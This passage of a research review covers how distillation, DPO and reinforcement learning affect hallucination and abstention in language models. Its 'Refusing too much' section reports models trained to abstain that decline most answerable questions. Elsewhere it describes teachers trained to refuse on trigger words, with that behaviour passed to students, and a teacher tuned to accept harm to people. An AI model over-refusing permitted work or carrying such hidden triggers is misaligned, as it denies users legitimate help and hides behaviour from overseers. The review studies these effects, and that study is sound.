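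A second part of the method skips whole batches when the teacher seems unreliable and the student does not. To estimate reliability, it runs each model several times with random parts switched off and measures how much the predictions disagree. If the rule works as intended, the teacher should be less factual on the skipped text. The OpenLLaMA teacher's factuality score was 25.2 on skipped text and 28.6 on the rest, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.06). A second check was further from significance (p = 0.26), so Sengupta and colleagues don't claim that the rule picks out the teacher's falsehoods. The rule adds about 40% to training time for instruction-following and up to 170% for code.

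### Teachers that prefer wrong answers

On-policy distillation assumes that the teacher can distinguish the student's good answers from its bad ones. Zhan and colleagues tested this by sampling 16 responses per prompt from ordinary students and comparing the distillation loss on right and wrong ones. When the wrong response has the lower loss, training favours it.

How often the loss favoured the wrong response depended on the task. With Gemma 3 teachers and a 4B student, it did so on 22% to 27% of mathematics prompts and up to 39% of common-sense questions. With Qwen3 teachers and a 1.7B student, it did so on 60% to 66% of prompts from SuperGPQA, a hard test of specialist knowledge. A larger teacher did not reliably help. Moving from the 8B to the 32B Qwen3 teacher lowered the rate on common-sense questions from 37% to 32% but raised it on SuperGPQA from 60% to 66%.

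These rates come from unmodified models, so they are relevant to normal distillation, but they don't directly measure the teacher's knowledge. The loss sums the difference between the student's and teacher's log-probabilities over a whole response, so length and style can affect it as well as correctness.

The paper's examples of hallucination come from a different experiment, in which Zhan and colleagues used reinforcement learning to create "undistillable" teachers, which keep their accuracy but differ as much as possible from a small model. The Gemma 3 12B teacher still answered 79% of the common-sense questions correctly, but distilling it cut the 4B student's score from 69% to 28%. With an ordinary teacher, the student scored 71%.

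All the confident false answers that the paper analyses come from students of the deliberately altered teachers. Zhan and colleagues hypothesize that reinforcement learning teaches a model to guess and that distillation passes on its overconfidence, but they do not compare teachers that guess more with teachers that guess less. Their examples show that an accurate teacher can still ruin a student, but they do not show that ordinary distillation spreads overconfidence.

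### What happens to uncertainty

Sequence-level distillation usually gives the student one sampled answer per prompt, even if the teacher would answer differently on another try. Cui and Pei (2026) distinguish two effects of this in *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* A student's answers may vary too little compared with its teacher's, and separately trained students may differ from one another by chance.

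They studied the effects in language models by distilling GPT-2 into several copies of the smaller DistilGPT2, using BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions. The students' answers covered a narrower range than the teacher's. Small random changes to the starting weights also produced noticeably different students, so distillation results from a single run, including Tang and Yang's, should be treated with caution.

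The evidence that distillation narrows a student's output distribution is mixed. Cui and Pei's proof assumes that the students' average distribution is no more spread out than the teacher's, which is most of what it sets out to show. They found that this assumption held for nearly every prompt when they used differences between sentence embeddings as a stand-in for entropy. But the distilled students' answers varied more than those of a student fine-tuned directly on the reference answers, with an average distance between answers of 0.68 compared with 0.51.

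A simple remedy is to sample k answers from the teacher. If each is a number with independent noise of variance σ², their average has a variance of

σ² / k

In linear regression, the student's weights are a linear function of its training targets, so the variance between students falls by the same factor. Cui and Pei prove this only for linear regression. In their language models, the gains were much smaller:

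| Teacher answers per prompt | Similarity to the reference | Extra noise from distillation | Variance between students |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.319 | 0.173 | 0.015 |
| 3, averaged | 0.352 | 0.150 | 0.016 |
| 5, averaged | **0.365** | **0.136** | 0.017 |

Under the 1/k rule, using five answers would have cut the extra noise to 0.035. The extra noise fell by only about a fifth, and the variance between students did not fall.

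The first column is only the average similarity between sentence embeddings of the student's answer and the reference, though Cui and Pei describe it as a reduction in hallucination. An answer could score well despite naming the wrong gene if the rest of the sentence matched, and a correct answer could score badly because it used different words. The students that learned from five answers also saw more varied text, which might by itself bring their wording closer to the reference.

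Stated confidence measures overconfidence more directly. In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) asked models to end each answer with the probability that it was right. They tested SDFT, Shenfeld and colleagues' method, and a related method, SDPO. In both, the teacher is the same model as the student but has extra information in its prompt, such as a correct solution. The table gives their results for Qwen3 8B on science questions, with accuracy calculated from the stated confidence and the gap between confidence and accuracy.

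| | Accuracy | Stated confidence | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before distillation | 31.0% | 89.7% | 58.7 points |
| SDFT | 49.1% | 97.2% | 48.1 points |
| SDPO | 80.6% | 93.5% | 12.9 points |
| SDFT with corrected confidence | 50.0% | 38.2% | −11.8 points |
| SDPO with corrected confidence | 80.3% | 77.0% | **−3.3 points** |

In these figures, confidence rose in all eight combinations of model, task and method, but accuracy rose by more, so the gap between them shrank every time. Most of the models were still badly overconfident after distillation, though less so than before. This supports a weaker claim than the paper's, which attributes severe overconfidence to on-policy distillation.

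The theoretical argument is close to Gao's point about imitating someone who knows more. If a student solves a problem 40% of the time and a teacher that has seen the solution solves it 98% of the time, a student that copies the teacher's confidence will state 98%. Zhang and colleagues correct this by sampling several answers from the student, checking how many are right, and replacing the stated confidence in the training text with that share. The rest of the answer still comes from ordinary distillation, so accuracy barely changes. The method needs an automatic way to check answers, but for tasks without one, Zhang and colleagues suggest a substitute based on agreement between answers.

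The same argument should apply when the teacher's advantage is a larger store of facts, but these experiments don't test that. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that, for AI agents, it is largely untested whether calibration carries over to smaller students.

### Whether a habit of guessing carries over

A teacher could also pass on a general tendency to guess or to abstain. None of the experiments above tests this for questions answered from memory, and the closest evidence is about other behaviors.

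In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) made two versions of Qwen3 32B, one more willing to accept harm to people to meet a goal and one less willing. Both answered the same questions, mostly from science and mathematics. Tang and Yen kept only the questions that every version could answer correctly, then trained smaller models with different base models on the correct answers. In management scenarios, which were absent from the training data, a Qwen2.5 7B student of the more willing version avoided harm 31% of the time, compared with 59% for a student of the less willing version. For Granite 4.1 8B students, the figures were 28% and 52%.

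The habit also transferred through the teachers' probabilities alone. When the students wrote the text and the teachers only scored it with reverse KL, the differences were 7 points for Qwen2.5 and 9 for Granite. The effect was weaker with teachers built from a Mistral model, and with those teachers it was small for Granite.

If guessing spreads in the same way, a developer could not remove it by deleting the teacher's wrong answers, because training on the correct answers would spread it too. Tang and Yen traced part of the effect to the roughly 2% of tokens where the two teachers would have written different words. Ignoring those tokens in training cut the gap from 28 to 20 points for Qwen2.5 and from 23 to 10 for Granite.

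Useful abstention is harder to pass on than a general attitude, because the model must abstain on some questions and answer others. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of conditional behavior by training teachers to refuse whenever a prompt contained certain trigger words. They then distilled the teachers on Dolly, a set of everyday instructions, with no examples of the full trigger. With the most effective trigger, the teachers refused at least 99% of the time.

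| Student | Trained on the teacher's text | Trained on the teacher's probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 3.0% | 69.0% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.0% | 19.0% |
| Gemma 4B | 1.5% | **85.5%** |
| Gemma 2B | 0.0% | 56.5% |

The results for knowledge were different. When Mansurov and colleagues trained teachers on questions from GPQA, a hard science test, the students' average GPQA score rose by 4.8 points through either route, even though the students had trained only on Dolly. That gain is about ten questions, so it is uncertain for any one student.

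The contrast in refusals may arise because soft labels record a small rise in the probability of refusing even when the teacher answers, whereas sampled text almost never shows it. Soft labels might likewise pass on a teacher's rare abstentions better than its text does. But those abstentions may not match the gaps in the student's knowledge, because a trigger word is the same for both models, while the student lacks some knowledge that the teacher has, as in the birthday example.

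On-policy distillation is also harder if the student rarely abstains at first. *Solving Without Stopping* shows this problem with a different behaviour, ending a long chain of reasoning. Where a student ended its reasoning, the teacher typically gave stopping a probability between 0.67 and 0.98. In a typical response that reached the length limit, the teacher never gave stopping a probability above about one in ten million. Training therefore kept some of the student's existing stops, mostly those after a right answer, and taught it no new ones. The share of responses in which the 0.6B student finished its reasoning fell from 58% to 11% within the first ten training steps.

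The smallest student also gave far fewer wrong answers afterwards, largely because it often gave no answer. A test that counted only false statements would have recorded this as an improvement.

The same could be true of abstention, since on-policy training can only reinforce "I don't know" if the student already gives it some probability. A developer may need to teach it with supervised examples first, as Goldberg suggested for reinforcement learning. With suitable prompts, on-policy distillation can work well for questions about a supplied passage. *Contrastive On-Policy Distillation via Dual-Branch Supervision* (2026) reports that students trained this way abstained correctly more often than their strong teacher. In that task the student can check the passage for an answer, whereas a student answering from memory has to judge what it knows.

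## Experiments on preference optimisation and reinforcement learning

Supervised fine-tuning gives a student model only answers to copy. Preference optimisation and reinforcement learning can also make bad answers less likely, so they can teach the student not to guess, but they can just as easily teach it to guess more, depending on which answers the developer rewards.

In these experiments, Microsoft's phi-4 learned from GPT-4o, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces. The others are general Llama and Qwen models without a named teacher, so their results apply to distilled models only by analogy.

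### When "I don't know" should win

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced DPO as a way to learn from preferences without reinforcement learning. The developer keeps a frozen copy of the student and trains on pairs of responses to the same prompt. If S is the student's probability for a whole response and R is the frozen copy's, the loss for one pair is

loss = −log σ(β · log [S(preferred) / R(preferred)] − β · log [S(rejected) / R(rejected)])

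Here σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), and a larger β keeps the student closer to the copy. Because the loss depends only on how the probabilities of the two responses change relative to each other, it can fall even when the preferred response becomes less likely, as long as the probability of the rejected one falls further.

Suppose a user asks for someone's birthday and there are three candidate responses: the right date, a wrong date and "I don't know". The right date is always the best response and the wrong date the worst. But a student model that never learned the birthday can't pick out the right date, so its only choice is whether to give a date. If the training pairs rank the right date above "I don't know", this student mostly learns to attempt questions it can't answer. It needs pairs that rank "I don't know" above its own wrong dates, whereas a student that usually gets the birthday right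 needs pairs that rank the right date first.

A developer can get both by sampling the student's own attempts and pairing each with "I don't know", preferring the attempt when it is right and the abstention when it is wrong. If attempts are right with probability p, and training changes only whether the student answers, the loss is lowest when

new odds of answering = old odds · [p / (1 − p)]^(1/β)

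The table shows a student that starts by answering 90% of the time, with β = 0.5.

| Chance that an attempt is right | Pairs that prefer answering | Answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 99% |
| 50% | 50% | 90% |
| 20% | 20% | **36%** |

The direction switches at a 50% chance of being right. A smaller β makes the switch sharper, and at β = 0.1 the student in the last row would almost never answer. This follows from the formula but assumes the student can tell which questions it is likely to get wrong.

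### Ranking answers by their facts

In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) used DPO to favour the more accurate of two long answers. They had 7-billion-parameter Llama models write several biographies of each person and several answers to each medical question. They then split each text into claims and preferred the text whose claims scored higher for accuracy.

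They calculated the score in two ways. The first was the share of claims that Wikipedia supported. The second needed no reference text. They turned each claim into a question, sampled 20 answers from Llama 1 7B, and used the share that agreed with the most common answer. The table shows the average number of true and false claims per response.

| Model and training | Biographies, true / false | Medical answers, true / false |
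|---|---|---|
| Llama 1, SFT | 13.8 / 12.2 | 10.8 / 6.3 |
| Llama 1, DPO with Wikipedia | 14.8 / 3.8 | 10.9 / 4.5 |
| Llama 1, DPO with confidence | 10.6 / **2.9** | 12.3 / 6.9 |
| Llama 2, SFT | 12.2 / 5.2 | 11.8 / 6.8 |
| Llama 2, DPO with Wikipedia | 17.1 / **2.0** | 12.5 / 3.5 |
| Llama 2, DPO with confidence | 11.3 / 2.1 | 11.4 / 4.8 |

Using Wikipedia as the reference reduced the number of false claims in every case without reducing the number of true ones. When answers were ranked by confidence instead, Llama 1 made about a quarter fewer true claims in biographies and slightly more false claims in medical answers. Agreement between samples is a weaker guide than a reference text because a model can be consistently wrong.

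The same kind of automatic check both ranked the training pairs and scored the results, which could exaggerate the gains. However, human reviewers found a similar improvement in Llama 1's biographies, from 58% to 85% of facts correct. The people in the test were well known, so the experiment doesn't show what these models would write about someone obscure. GPT-4 also judged the tuned model less conversational in 77.5% of 40 Llama 1 samples.

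All the preferred texts came from a Llama model of the same size. Lin and colleagues tested preferred texts from a better-informed source. In a pilot with Llama 2 7B, they used biographies that the model wrote with retrieved documents as the preferred responses and biographies it wrote from memory as the rejected ones. The biographies written with retrieval were better, averaging 18.6 true and 15.9 false claims. After DPO, however, the model averaged 12.7 true and 34.9 false claims. When both responses in a pair came from memory and a fact-checker ranked them, the trained model averaged 15.4 true and 20.7 false claims.

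This suggests a risk for distillation, where a developer may well train the student to prefer a teacher's answer to its own. Lin and colleagues used retrieval rather than a larger teacher, but it created the same kind of gap in information.

A response preferred for its accuracy can still contain false sentences, and ordinary DPO makes these more likely along with the true ones. *Mask-DPO* (2025) avoids this by training only on the correct facts in the preferred response and the incorrect facts in the rejected one.

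### What helpfulness preferences do

Most preference data ranks answers by general quality, and longer, more detailed answers tend to rank higher. To measure the side effects of training on such data, Lin and colleagues trained Llama 2 70B on different kinds of preferences. They measured helpfulness as the share of comparisons each model won against the version trained only on helpfulness preferences.

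| Training | Helpfulness | True claims per biography | False claims per biography |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 27.1% | 21.1 | 26.8 |
| SFT, then helpfulness preferences | 50.0% | 24.6 | **35.0** |
| SFT, then factuality preferences | 40.8% | 19.8 | **23.9** |
| SFT, then both | 51.7% | 23.7 | 30.3 |
| SFT partly on its own answers, then both | 51.2% | **25.9** | 28.5 |

Training on helpfulness preferences made biographies 22% longer and added an average of 8.2 false claims and 3.5 true ones to each. On a set of other factual prompts, the share of supported claims rose from 38.6% to 41.6%, but the number of false claims also rose, from 29.0 to 34.6, which a developer tracking only the share would have missed.

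Training on factuality preferences alone reduced false claims but lost much of the gain in helpfulness. Training on both factuality and helpfulness preferences kept that gain, but even the best combination produced more false claims than SFT. The model is five times the size of phi-4, so smaller students may respond differently.

### phi-4 and the limits of its own knowledge

*Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024) describes a 14-billion-parameter model trained largely on synthetic text. Synthetic documents supplied 40% of its pretraining tokens, and rewritten web pages another 15%. The team kept some ordinary web text because an experimental model trained entirely on synthetic data hallucinated more. That model also scored 14.8 points below its predecessor, phi-3-medium, on TriviaQA, but slightly higher on MMLU.

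Without further training, phi-4 almost never admitted ignorance. Asked to name the 297th-highest-ranked tennis player, it would make up a plausible answer. To change this, Abdin and colleagues first ran phi-4 several times on trivia questions to estimate how often it was right. GPT-4o then wrote a correct answer and a refusal for each question, along with an impossible variant, such as asking when an invented Edgar Greenwood crossed the Atlantic instead of Amelia Earhart. The team used these in two ways:

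- For SFT, the target was the correct answer if phi-4 was usually right and a refusal if it was usually wrong. Every impossible question got a refusal.
- For DPO, the correct answer beat a refusal if phi-4 was sometimes right, and a refusal beat a wrong answer if phi-4 was sometimes wrong.

The DPO pairs contained only the first five tokens of each response, which focused training on how a reply begins. A question that phi-4 answered correctly one time in five could produce both a pair that favours answering and a pair that favours refusing. The SFT rule is clearer because it assigns such a question a refusal.

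OSS Report's *phi 4* gives the model's rates on SimpleQA before and after post-training. The correct share below is the remainder.

| | Base model | Final model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | **6.8%** | 3.1% |
| Wrong | 90.0% | **15.8%** |
| Not attempted | 3.2% | 81.1% |
| Hallucination rate | 97% | **16%** |

For every 100 questions, phi-4 gave 74 fewer wrong answers and about 4 fewer correct ones. It lost more than half of its correct answers, although some of those were probably lucky guesses. It chose which questions to decline better than chance, since declining at random would have left only about 1.3 correct answers per 100. Still, five out of six answers it gave were wrong.

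The headline score gives no sign of the improvement. Abdin and colleagues report a SimpleQA F-score of 3.0 for the final model, below the 7.6 of phi-3, and argue that the F-score is a poor measure when accuracy is this low. (The rates above imply an F-score of 5.2, so the published 3.0 may be the share of correct answers.)

This is the closest real example of training a student to match its own knowledge instead of its teacher's. The team did not publish a run without the abstention data, so it is not a controlled experiment. The SimpleQA score had already dropped to 3.7 after SFT, so DPO probably did not cause most of the change. Abstention and safety examples together made up about 1% of the pairs in the first DPO round and 5% in the second.

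The harm to performance outside SimpleQA is also uncertain. Abdin and colleagues don't report how often phi-4 declines easier questions that it could answer. Its DROP score fell from 82.8 after SFT to 75.5 in the final model, but several things changed in between. The model still sometimes makes up a biography when asked about a plausible but unfamiliar name.

### Correctness alone removes refusals

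In reinforcement learning, the student's choice between guessing and abstaining depends on the reward. Suppose it has a 20% chance of being right.

| Reward for right / abstaining / wrong | Expected reward for guessing | Reward for abstaining | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 0 / 0 | 0.2 | 0 | Guess |
| 1 / −1 / −1 | −0.6 | −1 | Guess |
| 1 / 0 / −1 | −0.6 | **0** | Abstain |

The first two rewards have only two values, so a wrong answer and an abstention earn the same. Penalising both equally still favours guessing, because a guess might be right. The third reward makes abstaining the better choice whenever the chance of being right is below 50%.

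In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) tested the effect of rewarding only correct answers. They trained four models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. Every prompt told the model to reply "I don't know" if it did not know the answer. They then tested the models on questions with no answer, including mathematical problems that lacked a necessary fact. All four models refused less often after training. On one set of unanswerable word problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% before training and 8% afterwards.

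As a remedy, they replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions and rewarded refusals on those. The table compares training on this mixture with training on ordinary problems alone. It shows refusals on SelfAware, a set of unanswerable factual questions such as where all aliens are located, and average accuracy on five mathematics tests.

| Model | Refusals, ordinary → mixed | Accuracy, ordinary → mixed |
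|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 16% → 35% | 49.4% → 47.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1% → 94% | 52.8% → 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 9% → **99%** | 53.4% → 49.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 1% → 70% | 33.8% → 31.8% |

The refusals carried over from mathematics to other subjects, but accuracy fell by 2 to 4 points. The smallest model learned much less from the same mixture. It needed about 30% unanswerable problems before it refused most of the test questions, which suggests that a small student may need more abstention data than a large one.

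Nobody can answer these questions, whereas a distilled student usually fails on questions that have an answer it never stored. The mixed reward does not directly address that problem. On an answerable question, a wrong answer and an "I don't know" both earn zero, so refusing has the higher expected reward only if the model assigns a higher probability to the question being unanswerable than to its guess being right. Shi and colleagues did not test answerable factual questions. A model that refuses 99% of unanswerable questions may also refuse many that it could answer.

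Some of the training refusals were also mistaken. In a manual check of 300 samples, about 13% of the modified problems were faulty, for instance because they could still be answered.

### Rewarding facts in a distilled student's reasoning

A reward can also depend on whether the facts a model states in its reasoning are correct. Ren, Qiao and colleagues (2025) tried this on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B in *KnowRL*. They were concerned that reasoning distillation teaches a student the form of its teacher's reasoning without checking the facts in it.

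They first fine-tuned the student on 1,798 more answers from DeepSeek-R1, then used reinforcement learning on 3,177 factual questions. Apart from a reward for correct formatting, a correct answer earned 2 points and any other answer earned

−1 + f, where f = min(supported facts in the reasoning / 15, 1)

This reward never favours abstaining. If the student has a chance p of being right, guessing earns on average p · (3 − f) more than answering "I don't know" with the same reasoning. At 20% confidence and f = 0.5, the advantage is half a point. The reward also counts supported facts but subtracts nothing for false statements.

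| Training | SimpleQA | Chinese SimpleQA | GPQA (science) | AIME 2025 (mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original distillation | 1.9% | 11.2% | 34.3% | **16.7%** |
| DPO, with DeepSeek-R1's answers preferred | 3.2% | 12.3% | **37.4%** | 13.3% |
| SFT on DeepSeek-R1's answers | 4.1% | 12.7% | 30.3% | **16.7%** |
| Factual rewards without the extra SFT | 1.3% | 11.0% | 34.3% | 6.7% |
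| Extra SFT, then factual rewards | **4.6%** | **13.9%** | **37.4%** | 13.3% |

Most of the SimpleQA gain came from more distillation, since SFT alone raised accuracy to 4.1%. Without the extra SFT, the factual reward did not help, though the full method preserved science reasoning better than SFT alone. The AIME differences are small, given that one problem is worth more than 3 points.

SimpleQA accuracy here covers only the questions the student attempted, so over 95% of its attempted answers were still wrong. Without the number of attempts, we can't tell whether it learned to answer more questions or to skip more of the hard ones. Ren and colleagues also found that removing the reward for a correct final answer, while keeping the factual reward, raised SimpleQA accuracy to 6.2%. This result fits the concern about guessing, but it comes from a single run.

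The method worked less consistently on Skywork-OR1-7B-Preview, the model chosen to represent reinforcement learning. Its Chinese SimpleQA score rose from 13.3% to 16.2%, but its SimpleQA score fell from 5.2% to 4.6%.

### Separating wrong answers from abstentions

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, compared the second and third rewards in the earlier table directly. They used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning in which the student writes several responses to each question. Each response then gets a score relative to its group:

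advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. Suppose a group of eight contains one correct answer, five wrong answers and two abstentions. Under the two-valued reward, the wrong answers and the abstentions each have an advantage of −0.38. Under the three-valued reward, the wrong answers have −0.71 and the abstentions +0.71.

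If the group instead contains five correct answers and one wrong one, the three-valued reward gives the abstentions a negative advantage. The same reward can therefore discourage the student from abstaining on questions it usually answers correctly, without a separate list of those questions.

Wei, Yang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct on one set of questions and tested them on four. The table gives the average percentages of all questions when the models answered from memory.

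| Training | Llama, correct / wrong / declined | Qwen, correct / wrong / declined |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1 / 53.1 / 14.8 | 22.7 / 61.4 / 15.9 |
| SFT on correct answers | 24.8 / 75.2 / 0 | 21.3 / 78.7 / 0 |
| SFT with "I don't know" for unknown questions | 19.9 / 33.5 / 46.6 | 9.8 / **11.3** / 78.9 |
| Two-valued reward | **36.7** / 63.3 / 0 | **28.6** / 70.6 / 0.8 |
| Three-valued reward | 31.0 / **20.5** / 48.5 | 18.6 / 12.9 / 68.5 |

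The two-valued reward produced more correct answers and more wrong ones, because the models stopped declining to answer. A test that counted only correct answers would rank this reward first. With the three-valued reward, Llama gave 33 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions than before training, and only about 1 fewer correct answer. Qwen, which started with less knowledge, gave 49 fewer wrong answers and 4 fewer correct ones.

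The drop in correct answers looks larger when compared with the two-valued reward, which is the realistic alternative for a developer already planning to use reinforcement learning. Llama produced 6 fewer correct answers per 100, and Qwen produced 10 fewer. On MuSiQue, which requires combining several facts, Qwen's correct answers fell from 7.9% before training to 3.6% after. Weaker students may therefore lose a larger share of their correct answers when they are trained to abstain.

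The developer can adjust the balance between answering and abstaining by changing the reward for abstaining. If a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns −1 and abstaining earns a, then answering has the higher expected reward only when the chance of being right exceeds (1 + a) / 2. These results are for Llama on CRAG, the dataset it was trained on, with retrieved documents supplied.

| Reward for abstaining | Confidence needed to answer | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
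|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | **57.7%** | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | **15.8%** | 33.7% |

Raising the reward from −0.5 to 0 removed about seven wrong answers for each correct one lost. Raising it again to 0.5 lost more correct answers than it removed wrong ones. The second increase can still be worthwhile where false answers do a lot of harm.

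### Refusing too much

Training a model to abstain can make it decline questions it could easily answer. The clearest case in Wei, Yang and colleagues' results is a Llama model trained through SFT to say "I don't know". They sampled 256 responses to each question and applied that label to questions with no correct response. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the trained model declined 91.3% of the questions and solved 2.4%. It had solved 83.0% before this training. The model trained with the three-valued reward declined 2.7% and solved 84.6%.

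In reinforcement learning experiments, Wei, Yang and colleagues added a reward for abstaining on a fixed list of questions the model could not answer. The addition reduced wrong answers on CRAG from 39.5% to 30.6% with the two-valued reward, but increased them from 19.4% to 21.9% with the three-valued reward. The researchers suggest that the list becomes outdated as the model changes during training. A list made for a student model could become outdated in the same way if the developer measures what the student knows only once, before post-training.

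Research from 2026 suggests that over-refusal remains a problem. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for abstaining can greatly reduce wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models, which is less encouraging for small student models. *KARL* (2026) concludes that methods with an explicit reward for abstaining, including TruthRL, still refuse too often and lower overall accuracy.

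Newer methods try to adjust the incentive to abstain for each question. *TIAR* (2026) adapts abstention training to the question's difficulty. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which trains models that search for information, sets the starting reward for refusing at 1 minus the model's estimated chance of success. With a 20% chance, refusing would earn 0.8 and an attempt would earn 0.2 on average. With an 80% chance, the figures would be reversed.

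If the reward for refusing is too high, a student may learn to abstain in every response to a question. All the rewards in the group are then equal and every advantage is zero, so the question provides no training signal for answering again. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) studies this kind of collapse in reinforcement learning that penalises errors. *To Answer or to Abstain* guards against it by adjusting the reward for refusing from batch to batch.

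## Experiments on faithfulness to a supplied document

When the answer is in the prompt, a student model doesn't need to have stored it. Faithfulness therefore depends less on how many facts fit in the weights and more on whether the model attends to the source, copies it correctly and abstains when the source doesn't contain the answer. For example, a model with a billion parameters can report the rent from a lease it has never seen if it finds the right line and copies the figure correctly.

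Facts a model has already learned can interfere with its use of a supplied document. *FaithfulRAG* (2025) reports that performance fell by 9.7% to 29.9% when the retrieved text contradicted what the models had learned.

Distillation should be safer in one respect when the model answers from a supplied document. Gao's argument about imitation depends on the teacher knowing more than the student, but here both models read the same text. If the teacher correctly replies that the document doesn't give the answer, that reply is also correct for the student.

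### Soft labels and news summaries

Nguyen, He and colleagues (2025), in *Smoothing Out Hallucinations*, tested whether soft labels make summaries more faithful. They argue that a hard label teaches overconfidence, because it treats every reasonable alternative to the next word as impossible. They fine-tuned three students on Dolly, the set of everyday instructions, with the loss

cross-entropy on the training text + α · cross-entropy against the teacher's soft labels

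and compared them with students trained by ordinary SFT, where α = 0. The students then summarised news articles from two datasets they had not been fine-tuned on. CNN/Daily Mail has reference summaries of several sentences, while XSUM condenses each article into one.

The table shows the change from ordinary SFT to the largest α tried for each student. Consistency comes from a detection model from the company Vectara that tests whether the article supports the summary. The factual rate comes from a classifier based on the student's attention to the article compared with its attention to its own text.

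| Student and teacher | Consistency, CNN/Daily Mail | Consistency, XSUM | Factual rate, CNN/Daily Mail | Factual rate, XSUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7B and 13B | 86.3 → 87.7 | 73.8 → **76.2** | 94.8 → 93.9 | 91.2 → 89.7 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B and 70B | 93.5 → 93.8 | 79.2 → 80.9 | 80.7 → 78.0 | 59.1 → 59.6 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B and 32B | 92.3 → 92.5 | 76.0 → 77.6 | 89.5 → 90.2 | 71.6 → 73.6 |

Consistency rose in all six comparisons, by 0.2 to 2.4 points, but the factual rate fell in three of them. Smaller values of α had little effect, and for Llama 3.1, an α of 0.01 or 0.1 did not improve consistency. Results also varied with the learning rate and batch size, with standard deviations of 0.5 to 1.7 points for consistency under ordinary SFT, so only the XSUM gains stand out much.

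The largest result, for Llama 2, has a second possible cause, because that student also trained on text its teacher had written. The comparison also leaves out the students' scores before fine-tuning. Training on Dolly may have made all of them less faithful, in which case soft labels only made the decline smaller.

One example shows both the benefit of distillation and the difficulty of judging it. Given an article about the rugby player Josh Strauss joining Sale Sharks, the Qwen student trained by ordinary SFT ignored the news and wrote a history of the club from memory. The distilled student kept to the story but added that Strauss had signed a "two-year contract". Nguyen and colleagues call this a minor refinement, but the article, as printed in their paper, doesn't give the contract's length.

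### Self-training against distilling GPT-4o

A stronger teacher is not always worth its cost. In *Winning Big with Small Models*, Lewis, White and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 8B to answer customers' questions from sections of a Samsung television manual. GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B each wrote two questions with answers for each of 208 sections, giving 416 examples per model. The researchers then trained one copy of Llama on GPT-4o's examples (distillation) and another on Llama's own (self-training).

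The researchers measured the share of supported claims on 50 questions, and three linguistics students labelled answers to 100 questions. Half of the 100 were noisy questions from online forums, many of which were not answered in the manual. The label "good" includes answers that say "I don't know" when the supplied section lacks the answer.

| Model | Claims supported | Hallucinated answers | Good answers |
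|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, no fine-tuning | 90.8% | 13 | 75 |
| Distilled from GPT-4o | 91.2% | 9 | 78 |
| Self-trained | 92.1% | 7 | 82 |
| Self-trained, with "I don't know" examples | **94.6%** | **6** | **91** |
| GPT-4o itself | 93.2% | 9 | 88 |

The two methods were about equal on this task. Self-training gave two fewer hallucinated answers in 100, which is too small a difference to show that it is better. On a larger set of questions written by people, the distilled student did slightly better, with 89.6% of claims supported compared with 88.8%, but that difference was not significant either.

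GPT-4o corrected both sets of examples, so self-training was not fully independent of the teacher. These corrections may have affected the results. In a related test on answers to crowdsourced questions, students scored 88.0% when trained on uncorrected answers, 89.7% when trained on GPT-4o's corrections, and 82.0% when trained on corrections by Llama 3 70B.

Lewis and colleagues suspect that exposure bias held the distilled student back. This is the mismatch, which on-policy distillation also addresses, between the text a student trains on and the text it writes itself. Training text that resembles the student's own should narrow that gap. To test this, they measured perplexity, which is higher when a model finds a text more surprising, and calculated for each section

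difference = perplexity of GPT-4o's example − perplexity of Llama's example

They then built two blends of training data, each with half its examples from GPT-4o and half from Llama. The "best" blend used Llama's example where the difference was largest and GPT-4o's where it was smallest, and the "worst" blend did the reverse. Students trained on the best blend had 91.0% of their claims supported, compared with 88.3% for the worst (p = 0.001).

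Since both blends drew equally on the two writers, the writer's identity cannot explain the result. The result is good evidence that familiar training text helps, but weaker evidence for exposure bias, because the experiment did not measure whether mistakes built up over the course of an answer. Surprising examples might also differ from familiar ones in detail or difficulty.

The simplest addition to the training data helped most. The team copied 100 training questions, attached a random section of the manual to each, and had Llama 3 write a reply. When asked how to select Dynamic mode, for example, Llama 3 apologised that the section didn't cover this. Training on these examples raised the number of appropriate "I don't know" replies from 26 to 31 in 100, and the annotators found no mistaken ones. The resulting student was the only one with a significantly higher share of good answers than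 before any fine-tuning.

### Abstaining when the passage has no answer

SQuAD 2.0 tests the same ability on a much larger scale. Each question comes with a short passage, and about half of the 11,873 test questions have no answer in their passage. *Contrastive On-Policy Distillation via Dual-Branch Supervision* uses SQuAD 2.0 to compare several ways of training a student on its own text.

The contrastive method adds a second teacher that is weaker than the student. At each position, it considers the student's 16 most likely tokens and keeps those for which the student's probability lies between the two teachers', at least 0.05 away from each. The loss for each such token is

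−S · tanh(log [T_strong / T_weak])

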